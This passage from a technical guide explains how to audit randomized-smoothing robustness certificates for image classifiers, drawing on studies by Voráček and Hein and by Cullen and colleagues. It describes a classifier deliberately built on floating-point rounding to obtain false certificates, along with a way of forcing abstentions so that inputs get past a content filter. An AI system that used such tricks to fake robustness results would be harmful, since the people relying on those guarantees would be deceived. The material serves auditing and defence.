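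The class counts should add up to the number of copies drawn. Suppose a program draws 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5, of which 1,000 survive a filter and 900 of those get the label A. Dividing by 1,000 gives a lower bound of 0.867 and a claimed radius of 0.56. Dividing by 10,000 and using the joint probabilities of surviving the filter and getting each label gives a radius of about 0.20. The same mistake can happen without a deliberate filter, for example if the program drops copies on which the classifier timed out or returned no usable label. Those copies should count as votes against A.

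Another warning sign is a number of copies that varies from picture to picture, because the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the user fixed the number in advance. A program that samples until the radius is large enough needs the confidence sequences described earlier. If it instead samples until a set number of copies have passed a filter, it needs a third kind of calculation.

The votes must also be independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another label afterwards. A more likely fault is a network left in training mode, when many networks rescale each picture using others in its batch. To detect this, the auditor can rerun the same noisy copies in a different order and in different batches. A deterministic classifier should give each copy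 the same label as before.

### Is the arithmetic sound?

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers are small near zero and larger further away. When a program adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum to the nearest number it can store, so the set of possible results depends on the pixel value.

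Voráček and Hein illustrate this with a toy 8-bit format that has no number between 4.25 and 4.5. In this format, 6.5 − 4.5 is 2 and 6.5 − 4.25 is 2.25, so adding noise to 6.5 can never produce 2.125, even though the format includes that number. If a noisy value is 2.125, the original value therefore was not 6.5.

This breaks the proof, which relies on a noisy copy revealing little about the original picture. For most pixel values, there is another value at most 2/255 away that could not have produced about 1% of the noisy results. Suppose we make such a change to half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The chance that a noisy copy of the original could also be a noisy copy of the changed picture is then at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. The two pictures look the same, but their noisy copies overlap so little that the votes at one put almost no limit on the votes at the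 other.

To show that a classifier can exploit this, Voráček and Hein wrote one for a single pixel value. It subtracts 210/255 from the noisy value, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly what it started with. At σ = 0.5, essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, although the label is already different at 0, a distance of 0.82. (The researchers' main example uses a looser statistical bound and gives 1.26.)

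They then built an image classifier on the same principle, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes merged into two groups. It had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, yet every one of them had an adversarial example within distance 1. The rounding test needs only standard network layers, so a company that knew the test images could add it to an ordinary network and obtain excellent certificates, much as some car makers programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test.

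The repair is to round the noisy pixel values to whole steps of the 8-bit scale before the network receives them. This rounding comes after the noise and is the same for every picture, so it counts as part of the base classifier and the proof covers it. The program also no longer needs to add noise, because it draws the rounded values directly. It calculates the probability of each whole number to high precision, as the area under the bell curve from half a step below that number to half a step above, and uses 64-bit random integers to draw from these probabilities. For 100,000 copies of a full-size photograph, the chance that any value differs from an ideal draw is below four in a million.

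With the repair, the one-pixel example gets a correct radius of 0.6. On CIFAR-10 networks trained by Salman and colleagues, certified accuracy rose or fell by at most one percentage point, and the time per picture rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. That time requires drawing the noise once and reusing it for every picture. Drawing fresh noise for each picture raised the time to 31.7 seconds. Each certificate remains valid when the noise is reused, but false certificates may then occur together instead of independently. Reuse also requires that whoever chooses the pictures doesn't know the noise.

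Voráček and Hein found no ordinary trained network whose certificates were false because of rounding errors. Checking for this problem matters most when the company that issues the certificate also built the model. The warning sign is code that adds floating-point noise to the input and passes the result straight to the network. Half-precision arithmetic, which many systems use for speed, increases the risk because its rounding errors are around 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁸ for single precision.

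### Is the deployed system the certified one?

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, with the noise used during certification. It does not cover a system that runs f once on the clean picture, or one that picks a noise level for each picture without a proof that accounts for that choice.

An adversary inside the certified radius may also be able to force the prediction procedure to abstain, because systems usually predict with far fewer copies than they use to certify. For the worst-case classifier in the running example, with a certified radius of 0.64 and α = 0.001, the abstention rates are:

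| Length of the perturbation | Vote for A | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | under 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 87% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.53 | over 99% | 90% | about 0.1% |

Abstentions are much rarer on ordinary pictures. Cohen and colleagues measured a rate of 4% on ImageNet with 1,000 copies. The auditor should ask what the system does after an abstention. If a content filter lets a picture through whenever the classifier abstains, an adversary can get past it without leaving the certified radius. The user can prevent this by predicting with more copies, or by certifying a clear lead as described earlier.

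A processing step can also invalidate a radius if it comes before the noise. A denoiser that runs after the noise is part of the base classifier, so the proof covers it. A step before the noise changes the picture that the noise is added to, so the certified radius applies to the processed picture. Khilji and colleagues point out that a certificate for the original picture also needs a proven limit on how far apart the step can move two inputs.

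Many image programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation in the training data. If that is 0.25 and the program adds the noise afterwards, a certified radius of 0.64 protects only against changes up to length 0.16 in the original picture. Rounding causes a smaller loss. A system that rounds every value of a CIFAR-10 picture to the nearest thousandth before adding noise moves the picture by up to 0.028. Two pictures can therefore end up 0.055 further apart, and the auditor should subtract this from the radius. If the processing before the noise is a neural network, there is often no useful proven limit on how much further apart it can move two pictures, and then the original picture has no certificate.

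### Does an attack agree?

If a certificate is valid, every attack inside its radius must fail, apart from the rare errors that α allows. Attacks beyond the radius measure how much further the true robustness extends.

Cohen and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each correctly classified picture with a certified radius R, they searched for a perturbation that would change the answer. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the pictures and within 2R for 53%, so the true radius is less than twice the certified one for about half of the pictures. For the other 47%, the true radius may be larger than 2R, or the attack may have missed a closer perturbation. Part of the gap between the certified and true radii comes from the sampling ceiling.

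An attack that appears to succeed inside the certified radius needs its own statistical test, because the attacker also sees only a sample of votes. Suppose A still has 55% of the vote on an altered picture, so the certificate holds. In a sample of 100 noisy copies, A gets fewer than half the votes about 13% of the time. An attacker who tries 20 such pictures has a 94% chance of seeing at least one false success. Voráček and Hein raise this objection to a 2022 study by Jin and colleagues, which reported floating-point attacks on smoothed classifiers. As they read it, the study relied on simple majority votes and did not correct for the many candidates tried. They also could not reproduce its result.

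The attacks on AuditVotes avoided both problems by testing the final candidates on fresh copies and dividing the failure probability among all the tests. In a further experiment, Khilji and colleagues tested six promising candidates with a million new copies each, and only four passed. In one of the two failures, the new label had 12,135 surviving votes and the old one 11,556, a lead too small to meet the strict limit needed for so many tests.

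A failed attack is only weak evidence that a certificate is sound. The classifier built on rounding errors depends on the last digits of each pixel value, so a gradient attack would probably miss its weakness, but random changes reveal it at once. Voráček and Hein raised 512 randomly chosen pixel values of each CIFAR-10 test picture by 1/255, a perturbation shorter than 0.09. The vote fell from nearly 100% to 20% or less in a classifier whose certified radius at the original picture was 3.81. Auditors should therefore try simple random changes as well as sophisticated attacks.

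### Does the radius matter in practice?

A certificate can pass all these checks and still be of little use. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers now present them, may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays constant, when users want it to be correct. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and returns one particular class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5 it gets a certified radius of 0.34 for every picture. Certified accuracy on a test set would expose this classifier, but nobody knows the correct labels of the new pictures a deployed system receives.

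An altered picture can also have a certificate. In the two-pixel linear example, the original picture is 0.64 from the boundary. If an adversary moves it 1.28 straight across, it ends up 0.64 from the boundary on the other side. The wrong class then gets 90% of the votes, and the certified radius is the same as the original's. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

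This is too strong when the user knows a limit on how much the adversary can change the input. Suppose nobody can change a picture by more than 0.5, and the picture that arrives has a certified radius of 0.64. The original is then within the certified radius, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for an adversary with a known limit. The disagreement is therefore about whether real adversaries have such a limit and whether the certified radius is large enough to cover it.

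For full-size photographs, the certified radius is often too small to cover even a change nobody would notice. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by one step of the 8-bit scale produces a perturbation of length 1.52, and the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, in the results compared earlier, is 39.8%. Certificates cover this one-step change more often for the smaller pictures in CIFAR-10, where it has length 0.22 and the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 82.2%.

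Other harmless-looking changes are far outside any certified radius. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel completely changes the colour of a column of 32 pixels, which is a perturbation of length 9.8. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at σ = 1 is 3.81. Cullen and colleagues say that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover attacks such as shifts and rotations, and that an adversary needs only one kind of change that the defender left out. They also point out that a radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know the data, since every other picture in a collection might lie within that distance, or none might.

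They add that certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This matters mainly for systems that hide their vote counts, because attackers who have the model or can see the votes can calculate the radius themselves.

Cullen and colleagues also answer two possible objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to lead some owners to neglect other defences. They support this by comparison with privacy technology, where formal guarantees can turn into advertising, but give no evidence of how users of robustness certificates behave. The second objection is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand the limits. They answer that people without this background will eventually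 rely on the same claims. They propose that researchers develop shared, openly reviewed software, as the OpenDP project does for differential privacy. Such software would also make errors like the wrong denominator in AuditVotes easier to catch.

They also doubt that results on standard test sets carry over to other data, and the AuditVotes measurements support this doubt. Without the filter, the network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 39.2% on the CIFAR-10 test set and 24.0% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures of the same ten classes. The certificates were equally valid on both sets, but a much smaller share of the new pictures had one. Anyone relying on certificates should therefore measure certified accuracy on labelled pictures from the same source as the system's inputs.
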